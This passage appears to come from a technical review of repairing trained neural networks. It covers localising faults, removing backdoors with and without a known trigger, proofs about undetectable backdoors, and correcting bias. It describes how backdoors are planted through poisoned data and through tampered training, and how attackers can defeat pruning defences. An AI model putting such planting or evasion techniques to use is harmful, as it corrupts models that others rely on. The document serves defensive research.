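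Other researchers have adapted Arachne's scheme. *FairFLRep* uses this kind of localisation to find weights behind unfair decisions. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes NeuRecoverLite, which selects weights that affect misclassified inputs but not correctly classified ones, in the hope of breaking fewer correct predictions. *RepTran* (2026) extends the approach to Transformers, the type of network behind most language models and many recent image classifiers. It adds a score for neurons whose activity varies by different amounts on correctly and incorrectly classified inputs.

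### SHARPEN: scoring layers, then neurons

In April 2026 Sun and colleagues published SHARPEN, which they tested on backdoors, adversarial inputs and unfairness. It ranks neurons by Shapley value, a game-theory measure of each member's share of a team's winnings. That share is the average amount by which the total rises when the member joins, taken over every possible order of joining.

Suppose two neurons, A and B, push a road-sign classifier towards "speed limit". The score for that class is 0 with neither neuron active, 2 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 6 with both. A adds 2 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. B adds 0 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its value is 2. A test that activated one neuron at a time would miss B's contribution because B has no effect on its own.

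Exact Shapley values take far too long to compute for a real network. Sun and colleagues use an approximation called Deep SHAP, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on reference images and passes the credit back from the output in one sweep. To find a backdoor, they run the same triggered image through the faulty model and a clean one. A layer's score is

C(l) = average of |S_faulty(k) − S_clean(k)| over all units k in layer l,

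where S is a unit's Shapley value in each model. In one backdoored network, a 16-layer design called VGG16, the last two fully connected layers scored highest. Sun and colleagues selected these and two late convolutional layers, then ranked the neurons inside them by the same difference. For a convolutional layer they trace each suspect activation to the filter that produced it, and to the weights in that filter that contributed most.

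In a test on VGG13, a slightly smaller network, the repair worked best when it selected the top 20 neurons. With fewer, it missed some that needed changing, and with more, the search became harder.

### The objective and the search

SHARPEN then looks for a list of changes, δ, to the weights of the suspect neurons. It tries to minimise

D(δ) = w₁ × fault + w₂ × lost accuracy + w₃ × activation gap + w₄ × ‖δ‖².

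The fault term measures how much of the fault remains, such as a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR). The lost-accuracy term is zero unless accuracy falls. The activation gap is the difference between the repaired network's internal values on faulty inputs and the original network's values on normal ones. The last term penalises large changes to the weights. The program divides the fault term and the activation gap by their starting values so that neither dominates just because of its units.

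The user chooses how much weight each term gets. In the backdoor experiments, Sun and colleagues used weights of 20 for lost accuracy, 1 for the activation gap and 0.001 for the size of the change. They also included accuracy in the fault term, with a weight of 40 against 5 for the attack success rate, so the search strongly favored repairs that preserved accuracy.

They minimise D with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws a batch of candidate changes from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by D, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones. It also adjusts the distribution to favour changes that work well together, so if raising one weight helps only when another falls, later batches will tend to contain that combination. CMA-ES does not need gradients, but it would be impractical on a network's millions of weights, which is why the localisation step matters.

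### Results on backdoors

Sun and colleagues planted three kinds of trigger: a block of pixels (BadNets), a faint watermark (Blend) and a slight warping of the whole picture (WaNet). For each repair, they drew 1,000 samples from the test set and measured the ASR on the rest. They report relative changes, so a 99% fall takes an ASR of 97% to about 1%. The table converts these to ordinary percentages.

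| Model and data | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 97.3% | 0.9% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | Blend | 98.8% | 1.9% | 86.2% | 85.5% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 94.5% | 1.0% | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| ResNet18, GTSRB | BadNets | 99.4% | 0.1% | 86.9% | 93.0% |
| ResNet18, GTSRB | Blend | 99.9% | 0.0% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
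| ResNet18, GTSRB | WaNet | 92.8% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 93.7% |
| VGG16, ImageNet10 | BadNets | 94.6% | 0.2% | 90.7% | 80.4% |
| VGG16, ImageNet10 | Blend | 99.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% | 85.9% |
| VGG16, ImageNet10 | WaNet | 84.3% | 9.3% | 87.5% | 85.7% |

On VGG13, ASR fell by an average of 98.73% and accuracy by an average of 0.95%, both in relative terms. Accuracy rose on the road-sign models, apparently because the repair recovered some of what they had lost when the backdoors were planted. That loss seems to have been more than ten points, since the road-sign model that Sun and colleagues used for their adversarial tests, which had no backdoor, was 98.98% accurate. A competent attacker would avoid such an obvious drop, so in a real case there might be no lost accuracy to recover.

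VGG16, which Sun and colleagues trained on ten classes of larger photographs, was harder to repair. SHARPEN removed the pixel-block backdoor but lowered accuracy by about ten points. With the other two triggers, it lowered accuracy less but left an ASR well above the 5% limit set earlier for the road-sign company.

SHARPEN took about 181 seconds on VGG16, while CARE took 39,867 seconds, or about eleven hours, and barely reduced the backdoor. INNER is a more useful comparison because it cut the ASR by 75% to 85% in 618 seconds. The margins between methods need some caution, because one INNER result, a relative accuracy gain of 19.86% on a road-sign model, would imply a final accuracy of 104%.

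### Results on adversarial inputs and unfairness

An adversarial input is an ordinary input altered slightly to make a model produce a wrong output. The attacker calculates the alteration for each image, without needing to tamper with training. Sun and colleagues used FGSM, a simple attack that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. SHARPEN reduced the attack's success by 95.00% on VGG13 and 99.80% on ResNet18, and accuracy fell by less than 1% on each.

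Sun and colleagues collected images that had fooled the original model, used some for the repair and tested the repaired model on the others. The result is weaker evidence of security than it appears, because a real attacker could calculate new alterations against the repaired model.

The unfairness tests used two small networks, one predicting income from census records and the other judging credit applications. SHARPEN reduced measured unfairness by an average of 78.05%, with a 1.84% loss of accuracy. Unfairness by race in the census model fell by 90.80%, but unfairness by gender fell by only 57.14%. IDNN reduced gender unfairness by 72.22%, although it lost more accuracy. SHARPEN's choice of neurons was also useful with another search method. When Sun and colleagues kept the same suspect neurons but replaced CMA-ES, the average reduction rose to 87.40% and the accuracy loss to 3.02%.

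### The clean copy

SHARPEN localises a backdoor by comparing the compromised model with a clean one, which is the same network before the attack. The owner of a compromised model rarely has such a copy, and an owner who did could restore it instead of localising the backdoor.

One exception is an owner who has an old version but wants to keep improvements from a later, poisoned update. The experiments resemble that case, since Sun and colleagues trained each network for 100 rounds on clean data and then for ten more with the backdoor images. But a company that bought its road-sign classifier already poisoned has no earlier version. Training a separate clean classifier for comparison would not help, because neuron 128 in one network generally has a different function from neuron 128 in another.

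SHARPEN's repair step also uses triggered samples, so, like rank-one editing, it needs a known trigger. Once the company learns of the yellow sticker from the driver's report, it can make more samples by pasting stickers onto its own photographs.

### Does localisation find the cause?

These methods assume that the best place to repair a fault is where the network stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on facts in language models and found that it failed.

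They used causal tracing on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Given a prompt such as "Paris is located in", they first scrambled the model's internal representation of "Paris" so that it could no longer answer. They then restored the original values a few layers at a time. If restoring certain layers brought back the right answer, those layers seemed to carry the fact. Next, they tried to overwrite the fact with rank-one edits at different layers, and compared the tracing and editing results for 652 facts.

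Tracing was almost useless as a guide to where to edit. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Some layers were good places to edit whatever the fact, and where tracing had located that fact made almost no difference. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, which is closer to removing a backdoor, and using other editing methods, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

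They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the output of earlier layers, so an edit in one place can override information held in another. Their evidence concerns whole layers in two language models, tested on short factual prompts, so it does not show that localisation fails for a backdoor in an image classifier.

One argument for localisation is that repairs work much better on the selected neurons than on random ones. When Sun and colleagues tested this on a backdoored VGG13, changing the top-ranked neurons reduced the attack success rate by 99.12%, whereas changing the same number of random neurons reduced it by 0.51%. *Arachne* reports a smaller difference on GTSRB, where it corrected 13.0% of the sampled errors with its chosen weights and 0.9% with random ones.

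Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give a reason to distrust such comparisons. They studied an earlier claim that truthfulness in a language model depends on 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, small units that combine information from different words. With a simple edit, the 16 selected heads worked far better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets often worked as well as the selected set, and about as well as fine-tuning every layer. They also tested 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each enough to produce the full effect, though none of the five had looked important beforehand.

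The original comparison had shown which heads suited a particular simple edit, and SHARPEN's result could likewise depend on its repair method. Its search budget is limited, so repairs to random neurons may fail because CMA-ES does not find a good change, even if one exists. The difference between 99.12% and 0.51% shows that the ranking helps in practice, but not that the top-ranked neurons are where the backdoor is.

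The best direct test on image classifiers comes from *Arachne*, whose developers altered one weight at random until the model's answers changed, then checked where their method ranked that weight. On average, it ranked above 99.5% of the others for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and above practically all of them for GTSRB. That is impressive, but the Fashion-MNIST network has about 79,000 weights. If the ranking covered them all, about 400 others would still have ranked higher on average, and Arachne changes only about eight. Training also spreads a real fault over many weights, rather than the single one altered in this test.

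Much of the conflict disappears if localisation scores measure different things. Causal tracing measures where information is present. Arachne's gradient loss measures how the error would respond to a change in a weight, so it predicts the effect of a repair there. The attribution method that Yang and colleagues use to choose a layer also takes the planned edit into account, and it often picked the best layer in an image classifier. A score that accounts for the effect of a change can be a good guide to repair without identifying the cause of the fault. However, an owner who relies on such a score cannot assume that the repair has removed the original fault, because the change may only override it.

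### Do repairs carry over to another attack?

If localisation found a general weakness, a repair against one attack should also help against others. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) tested this with adversarial inputs. The method records which neurons are active on normal and on adversarial inputs. It silences neurons that are active only under attack and moves the values of other suspect neurons towards their usual level on normal inputs. It makes all these changes while the model is running, so the weights stay the same.

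On a classifier of handwritten digits, a repair based on the FGSM attack raised accuracy under FGSM from 5.89% to 73.1%, and under PGD, which repeats FGSM-like steps, from 3.5% to 73.84%. Accuracy on normal images fell only from 97.70% to 97.11%. But a repair based on APGD-DLR, a more elaborate attack, raised accuracy under FGSM to only 9.16%.

Some repairs made the model more vulnerable to a different attack. One based on SPSA, an attack that needs only the model's outputs, raised accuracy under SPSA from 4.14% to 87.54%, but accuracy under APGD-DLR fell from 40.56% to 25.21%. Ben Hmida and colleagues describe the transfer between attacks as partial, which understates the problem in this case. SHARPEN's adversarial results come from FGSM alone, so they don't show whether its repairs would help against other attacks or make them easier.

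## How is a backdoor removed when nobody knows the trigger?

Rank-one editing and SHARPEN both need images that carry the trigger. A company that distrusts the supplier of its road-sign classifier has only the model and some photographs it believes are clean. It does not know which pattern activates the backdoor, which class the attacker chose, or whether there is a backdoor at all. Most research on backdoor repair assumes the defender is in this position. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, usually allow the defender clean data equal to 5% of the training set. For GTSRB that would be about 1,960 photographs, or 46 per class.

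The obvious repair is brief fine-tuning on those photographs, and it often fails. Wei and colleagues write the ideal objective as

minimise (loss on clean images) − (loss on triggered images, measured against the attacker's class).

The second part would push the model away from the attacker's answer, but nobody can compute it without the trigger. Fine-tuning therefore minimises only the first part, and a backdoored model already does well on clean images. In Wei and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate (ASR) of a pixel-block trigger from 95.03% to 1.48%. For a trigger blended faintly into the whole image, it cut the ASR only from 99.92% to 96.11%.

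The methods below replace the missing part with an assumption about how backdoors work, and they tend to fail when the assumption is wrong.

### Pruning idle or easily disturbed neurons

*Fine-Pruning* assumes that a backdoor depends on neurons that are inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network, records each neuron's average activity in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. The first removals have no effect because those neurons are inactive on both clean and triggered images. The next removals disable the backdoor. After that, accuracy on clean images starts to fall, and the defender stops.

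In tests on three networks, the backdoor failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. A defender who cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR) can't tell when this has happened, so the researchers stopped removing neurons once clean accuracy had dropped by 4%. By then the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

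The same researchers showed that an attacker can defeat pruning by making clean and triggered images use the same neurons. They therefore fine-tuned the network briefly after pruning it, because fine-tuning can alter shared neurons without removing them. In some cases the combination reduced the attack success rate to 0% while lowering accuracy by only 0.4%.

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) look for neurons that are sensitive to small changes. Their method, ANP, multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ. It chooses δ and ξ, within a small range, to cause the most errors on clean images. These changes caused more errors in backdoored networks than in a clean one. The backdoored networks assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's class, although none carried the trigger. Wu and Wang's explanation is that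 a backdoor neuron gives almost no output on clean images, but a slight amplification can switch it on.

ANP then gives every neuron a mask m, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. All masks start at 1, and the program looks for values that minimise

α × L(m) + (1 − α) × max over δ, ξ of L(m + δ, 1 + ξ),

where L is the loss on clean images and α sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and stability. It alternates between a step that worsens the disturbance and a step that adjusts the masks against it. At the end it removes every neuron whose mask has fallen below a threshold.

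Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) needs little data because it chooses one value per neuron, and a ResNet-18 network has only 4,810 neurons, compared with about 11 million weights. With 500 clean images, ANP reduced the success rates of six attacks on CIFAR-10 to 3.98% or less and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.47 points.

Both pruning methods assume that some neurons serve the backdoor but not the normal task. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* that such repairs work less well when clean and backdoor features are entangled. Removing a shared neuron lowers accuracy, but leaving it in place may preserve the backdoor.

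### Reconstructing the trigger

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues try to recover the trigger from the model. They reason that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Making a normal classifier read every kind of sign as a speed limit should require altering many pixels, but in a backdoored one it requires altering no more than the trigger covers. For each class t, they therefore search for the smallest patch that makes the model classify images of all other classes as t.

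A patch consists of a colour pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ,

and the search minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|,

where ℓ is the loss for class t, |m| is the total size of the mask and λ sets how heavily size counts. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the clean images.

An outlier test then compares the patches for all the classes. Suppose the 43 patches for the road-sign classifier have a median size of 80 pixels, the median distance from that figure is 15, and the patch for one speed limit has a size of 15. Its anomaly index is

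|15 − 80| / (1.4826 × 15) ≈ 2.9.

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues treat a class as infected if its patch is unusually small and its index exceeds 2. All six of their backdoored models scored above 3, and all the matching clean models scored below 2. But in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the test also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor.

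In a GTSRB model, the trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, and the recovered patch had a size of 14.71 and appeared in the same place. In two face-recognition models, the patch appeared elsewhere and was less than a sixth of the trigger's size. Yet in every model the patch activated the same neurons as the real trigger, so it could still be useful for repair. The defender can prune those neurons, or use the patch as an estimate of the unknown trigger, pasting it onto clean images and fine-tuning the model to give the correct labels.

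The method assumes a small, fixed pattern and only a few infected classes. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, tested it on a backdoor that moves every image to the next class in the list. All ten classes were then equally easy to reach, and the repair reduced the attack success rate only from 85.02% to 82.88%. When seven triggers each targeted a different class, Neural Cleanse found none of them. It also left Wei and colleagues' model with the blended trigger unchanged, presumably because no patch stood out. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, report that such searches also miss triggers that are not fixed patterns of pixels, such as a change in the style of the whole image.

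### Training against the worst pattern

Zeng and colleagues' own method, I-BAU, needs neither a target class nor an outlier test. It looks for a single pattern δ that causes the most errors when added to every clean image, and trains the model to resist it:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

Here θ is the network's weights, xᵢ and yᵢ are the n clean images and their correct labels, and C limits the size of the pattern δ. Training against adversarial inputs uses a similar formula but computes a separate change for each image. I-BAU adds the same δ to every image because a backdoor trigger has to work on any image.

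Each round starts with δ at zero. With the weights fixed, the program changes δ in small steps to raise the loss, then changes the weights to lower it. Simply alternating these steps gave erratic results over 20 runs. One reason is that every change to the weights also changes which pattern is worst, and the simple version ignores this. If H is the average loss in the formula, I-BAU follows the gradient

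∂H/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ.

The first term is the direct effect of the weights on the loss. The second accounts for how the worst pattern shifts as the weights change. The program only approximates this shift because an exact calculation would be too slow.

On the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, I-BAU used 5,000 clean images to reduce the attack success rate (ASR) of every single-trigger attack from at least 95% to 5.11% or less. These included an attack that made the model label each class as the next one. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly. I-BAU took about eight seconds to bring the ASR below 20%, while Neural Cleanse took about half an hour because it searches for a trigger patch for every class.

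Backdoors were harder to remove on CIFAR-10, where the remaining attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 3.42% to 18.30% and repairing the class-shifting backdoor lowered accuracy by six percentage points. A model with no backdoor would assign about 10% of images to any given class if it guessed at random, so guessing can't explain the 18.30%.

I-BAU assumes that adding a pattern of limited size to an image imitates the trigger well. According to Zhu and colleagues, training on such artificial examples can work only if they activate nearly the same features as the backdoor and leave the image's normal content intact. If the added pattern damages the features that identify a stop sign, the model learns to recognize stop signs with damaged features, which may reduce accuracy without removing the backdoor.

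### Copying a cleaner model

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean images. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original becomes the student. For each image, NAD maps where a layer responds most strongly. It then fine-tunes the student to classify clean images correctly while matching the teacher's maps. If the student used to respond strongly to one corner of the picture, where the trigger would be, this training should shift its response to other areas.

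Neural attention distillation (NAD) works only if the teacher is cleaner than the student. In Wei and colleagues' results, ordinary fine-tuning left the blended trigger with an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.11%, so a teacher made that way would still have the backdoor. NAD left an ASR of 97.69%.

NAD's results also depend on how the defender prepares the images. Its standard procedure flips some of them left to right, which is harmless for a photograph of a cat but can change the meaning of a road sign. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on GTSRB, a road-sign dataset, accuracy fell from about 97% to between 10% and 48% after NAD.

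### Moving the weights away

Wei and colleagues' method, D3, starts from an observation about fine-tuning. Let θ₀ be the backdoored weights and θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning. They measured the loss at points along the line

θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀),

so that t = 0 is the original model, t = 1 is the fine-tuned one, and t = 2 adds the same weight difference a second time. Between 0 and 1, most of the backdoors they tested remained strong. Slightly beyond 1, the ASR fell sharply while the loss on clean images barely changed. Fine-tuning had moved in a useful direction but stopped too early.

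This suggests a very cheap repair, which is to calculate the weight difference once and apply it more than once. Wei and colleagues built D3 to look for a more distant solution directly. It minimises

−d(θₛ, θ₀,ₛ) + λ × max(0, clean loss − ε).

The first term rewards distance from the original weights. The second is a penalty that applies only when the loss on clean images exceeds ε. The subscript s means that D3 measures distance only in selected layers, in practice the linear ones near the output, because moving the entire network would make it overfit the small clean set. After each step, D3 rescales the selected weights to a fixed overall size. Otherwise it could increase the distance just by doubling every weight in the last layer, which would leave the predictions the same.

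Wei and colleagues justify this by assuming that the original weights sit at a minimum of the backdoor's loss, so that moving away from them raises the loss roughly in proportion to t². But the loss can be flat in some directions around a minimum, and moving the weights in those directions may not remove the backdoor. The approximation also holds only near the original weights, whereas D3 is meant to move far from them.

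The experiments provide stronger support. Wei and colleagues trained some backdoored models to reach unusually flat regions of the loss landscape, to make the backdoor harder to remove. The attack success rate (ASR) on these models was as high as 83.42% after fine-tuning, but no more than 2.74% after D3.

### Comparing the methods

The table shows the ASR after each repair in Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, with 5% clean data. WaNet warps the image slightly, LF hides its pattern in the low frequencies, and Input-aware uses a different pattern for each image. The last column shows the average clean accuracy over the five models.

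| Repair | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | LF | Input-aware | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.03% | 99.92% | 89.73% | 99.28% | 98.26% | 91.98% |
| Brief fine-tuning | 1.48% | 96.11% | 17.10% | 78.44% | 1.72% | 92.34% |
| Fine-Pruning | 57.13% | 99.26% | 1.09% | 98.97% | 0.04% | 92.12% |
| ANP | 4.88% | 84.88% | 2.22% | 39.99% | 1.32% | 91.77% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.27% | 99.92% | 7.53% | 1.41% | 0.76% | 91.71% |
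| NAD | 2.14% | 97.69% | 22.98% | 47.83% | 1.68% | 92.15% |
| I-BAU | 1.21% | 50.53% | 5.21% | 44.96% | 27.08% | 87.83% |
| D3 | 0.74% | 0.22% | 0.04% | 1.31% | 0.06% | 92.34% |

D3 did best against four of the five attacks and came second to Fine-Pruning by 0.02 points against the fifth. But D3's developers ran the comparison, and results for the same method vary widely between research teams. After ANP was applied, the blended trigger had an attack success rate of 0.46% in Wu and Wang's tests but 84.88% in the D3 developers' tests, even with five times as much clean data. After Fine-Pruning, the rate for BadNets was 5.34% in Wu and Wang's tests, 57.13% in Wei and colleagues' and 96.66% in Zeng and colleagues'.

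These figures may all be correct, since the teams used different networks, triggers and settings, but they show that a good published result is a poor guide to how the method will perform on another model. A researcher can check the ASR and choose a better pruning threshold. The road-sign company can check only clean accuracy, which in the table gives almost no indication of whether the backdoor is gone.

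Even together, the two measures miss some problems. Song and colleagues found that D3 can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on one class by about 25 points. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found that repaired models with a low ASR can quickly relearn the backdoor. They designed PAM to prevent this, and Zhu and colleagues later designed BI-BAU for the same purpose.

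### How much the clean data matters

All of these repairs need correctly labelled images that the attacker has not touched. Zeng and colleagues varied the number of these images for one attack on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse left an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.53% with 2,500 images, 25.66% with 500 and 99.92% with 100. I-BAU still reduced the ASR to 4.00% with 100 images, but accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%. On GTSRB, 100 images would be about two per class.

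The source of the images matters too. Song and colleagues cite a study in which the success of repairs varied substantially with where the clean data came from and how closely it matched the original data. Wei and colleagues tried D3 with 2,500 synthetic images in place of real ones, and the results barely changed. The ASR was 1.11% or less for three attacks, and accuracy was within half a percentage point of the result with real images. However, a generator had made those images to look like CIFAR-10. A company whose photographs come from another country or a different type of camera faces a bigger mismatch.

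Wei and colleagues suggest that a defender could also buy clean data, collect it online or extract it from a suspect dataset. Each route requires trusting somebody else's images. If the company got its "clean" photographs from the supplier of the poisoned model, some might contain the trigger.

### When some of the poisoned data turns up

Corrective unlearning is the repair of a trained model when the owner has the training data but has found only some of the poisoned images in it. Deleting those images and retraining may leave the backdoor almost fully working. Zeng and colleagues report that a backdoor had an ASR of 99.88% when 5% of the training images were poisoned and 98.58% when only 0.5% were, which is roughly the share that would remain if the owner of the first dataset found and deleted nine out of ten poisoned images.

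The images the owner has found are more useful as examples of the trigger. The owner can restore their correct labels and fine-tune the network on them, which supplies the missing part of the objective. The images may also reveal the rule behind the trigger, which matters if that rule is more complicated than a yellow sticker and covers patterns the owner has never seen.

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot make the rule that distinguishes inputs with the trigger from those without it practically impossible to learn. The attacker trained a model on labelled examples of both kinds, and the model learned to tell them apart. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kinds can repeat that training and get a model that does the same.

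Kaneko tested this on four language models. When a secret key made the trigger rule easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together. When a different type of key made the rule hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

The proof assumes that the defender has the weights, knows the training procedure and has enough representative examples. A few recovered images may not be enough, although the defender has some margin if the attacker used far more poison than necessary. The result also covers only learning the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

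### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a dishonest supplier who controls the training itself and so can do more than poison labels. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. They proved that such backdoors exist under two sets of conditions.

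The first proof applies to any classifier, but only against a defender who can query the model without inspecting its weights. It assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoor works like a digital signature, so without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. A defender who examines the weights might still notice the part of the network that checks the signature.

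The second proof holds when the defender has the weights and the training data, but only for two simple designs. Each has a single hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the layer after it. The supplier follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect the tampering, the defender would need an efficient way to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The problem involves lattices in one design and hidden patterns in random graphs in the other. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove the same for deep networks such as ResNet-18, and they left open whether these backdoors could survive further training.

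They showed that fine-tuning can be useless against a determined supplier. The supplier can rewrite any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes its weights, whatever the loss function. An owner who tried to fine-tune such a network would at least see that the weights had not changed.

The paper also considers a defence that does not depend on detection. The owner runs the classifier on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. This blocks any backdoor whose trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. But too much noise makes the classifier inaccurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise is added can use a larger trigger.

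Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger and almost nowhere else, and the defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. They proved that an efficient defence exists for any type of function that can be learned efficiently from examples, and for some types that are harder to learn. They also used a cryptographic method of disguising programs to show that no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size.

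### Removal without detection

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan returned to the problem with Shafer and another researcher in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). They compare their approach to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them first.

One example is a faulty program that adds numbers modulo n and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. Suppose n is 100 and the user wants 47 + 38. The user picks a random number, say 20, asks for 47 + 20 and 38 − 20, and then asks for the sum of the two answers, 67 + 18 = 85. This avoids the error if the program is wrong about 47 + 38 itself. The method uses three calls, so it fails at most about 45% of the time, and the user can repeat it with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

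The same approach can work on a classifier or other predictor if the true answers have enough mathematical structure. One of the paper's methods handles predictions that are close to a linear function of the input. For a suspicious input x*, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with x*, runs the model on both, and extends the line through their outputs to x*. The defender then repeats this with new points and takes the median of the results. Each point is chosen so that, taken alone, it looks like an ordinary random input. The attacker may have corrupted the model's outputs at x* and everywhere near it, which would defeat the noise method, but can't have corrupted its outputs on many ordinary inputs without lowering its accuracy.

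This method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input features, n. However, guaranteeing an error of at most δ at x* requires the model's error on most ordinary inputs to be below about δ/(20n). With 100 features, that is 2,000 times smaller than the error guaranteed for the repaired answer. A refined version loosens this requirement if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

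A second method produces a whole clean model. It applies when the inputs are strings of yes-or-no values, all strings are equally likely, and the true labels depend mainly on a limited number of patterns in those values, as they do when a short decision tree determines the labels. Because the suspect model is accurate overall, its answers must reflect the important patterns, whatever the attacker did. The defender uses the model only to list these patterns, then measures the strength of each from fresh labelled data. The resulting model is practically the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor.

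Both methods require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. They also require the inputs and true labels to have the right structure, which the defender usually has to assume. Photographs of road signs, for example, are not uniformly distributed, and nobody knows a linear function or short decision tree that picks out the pixels of a stop sign. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method of this type can work for every distribution of inputs, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

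## How is bias corrected in a model that is already trained?

"Bias" can mean that a model relies on an irrelevant cue or that it produces unequal outcomes for different groups. If a skin-lesion classifier relies on a coloured patch, a repair should make it ignore the patch. If a loan model refuses more creditworthy women than creditworthy men, a repair should change who gets a loan. A hair-colour classifier that has learned that blond people are women has both faults, because it relies on an irrelevant cue and misclassifies blond men more often than other people. But a loan model can produce unequal outcomes even if all the information it uses is relevant, in which case there is no cue to remove.

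### Finding a direction for the cue

Methods that remove a cue usually assume that the network represents it as a direction. When the network processes a picture of a lesion, each layer outputs a list of numbers, a. If adding a bright reflection to any picture shifts those numbers in roughly the same way, that shift is the direction that represents the reflection, v.

To estimate v, the owner collects images with the cue (q = 1) and without it (q = 0). All of them should come from the same class, because otherwise v would also capture the difference between, say, benign and malignant lesions. One approach trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets and uses its weights as v. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proposes a different estimate:

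v = cov(a, q) / var(q).

When q is always 0 or 1, this equals the average of a over the images with the cue minus the average over those without it.

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, added reflections to skin pictures and compared the resulting shifts with both estimates. They first calculated the estimates from matched pairs of the same picture with and without a reflection. On a scale where 1 means perfect alignment, the difference of averages scored 0.617 and the classifier's weights scored 0.343. When they used ordinary pictures from the dataset instead, the better estimate scored only 0.469.

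### Projecting the cue out

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced a family of repairs called Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) The projective version, P-ClArC, inserts a step after one layer that replaces a with

a′ = a − v(vᵀ(a − z)),

where v has length one and z is the average of a over images without the cue. The term vᵀ(a − z) measures how far an image lies from that average in the cue's direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that amount. Every image then has the same reading for the cue, so the later layers cannot use it to tell images apart. The original weights stay the same.

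A second version, A-ClArC, gives every image the cue, using the average over images that have it. The later layers then need brief fine-tuning, because they would otherwise assign every image to the class linked to the cue. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) describes a third version, RR-ClArC, which fine-tunes the network with an added penalty, λ(∇ₐf · v)². The penalty grows as the output f becomes more sensitive to small moves in the cue's direction, v, and λ sets its weight.

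Projection can also remove useful information. Suppose a layer has two features, one for pale skin and one for bright spots, and reflections raise both, so v = (0.6, 0.8). Let z = (0, 0). A picture with a strong reflection, (3, 4), becomes (0, 0), as intended. But a picture of pale skin with no reflection, (1, 0), becomes (0.64, −0.48). Its pale-skin value falls by about a third, and its bright-spot value becomes negative. Projection leaves other features unchanged only if they are at right angles to v.

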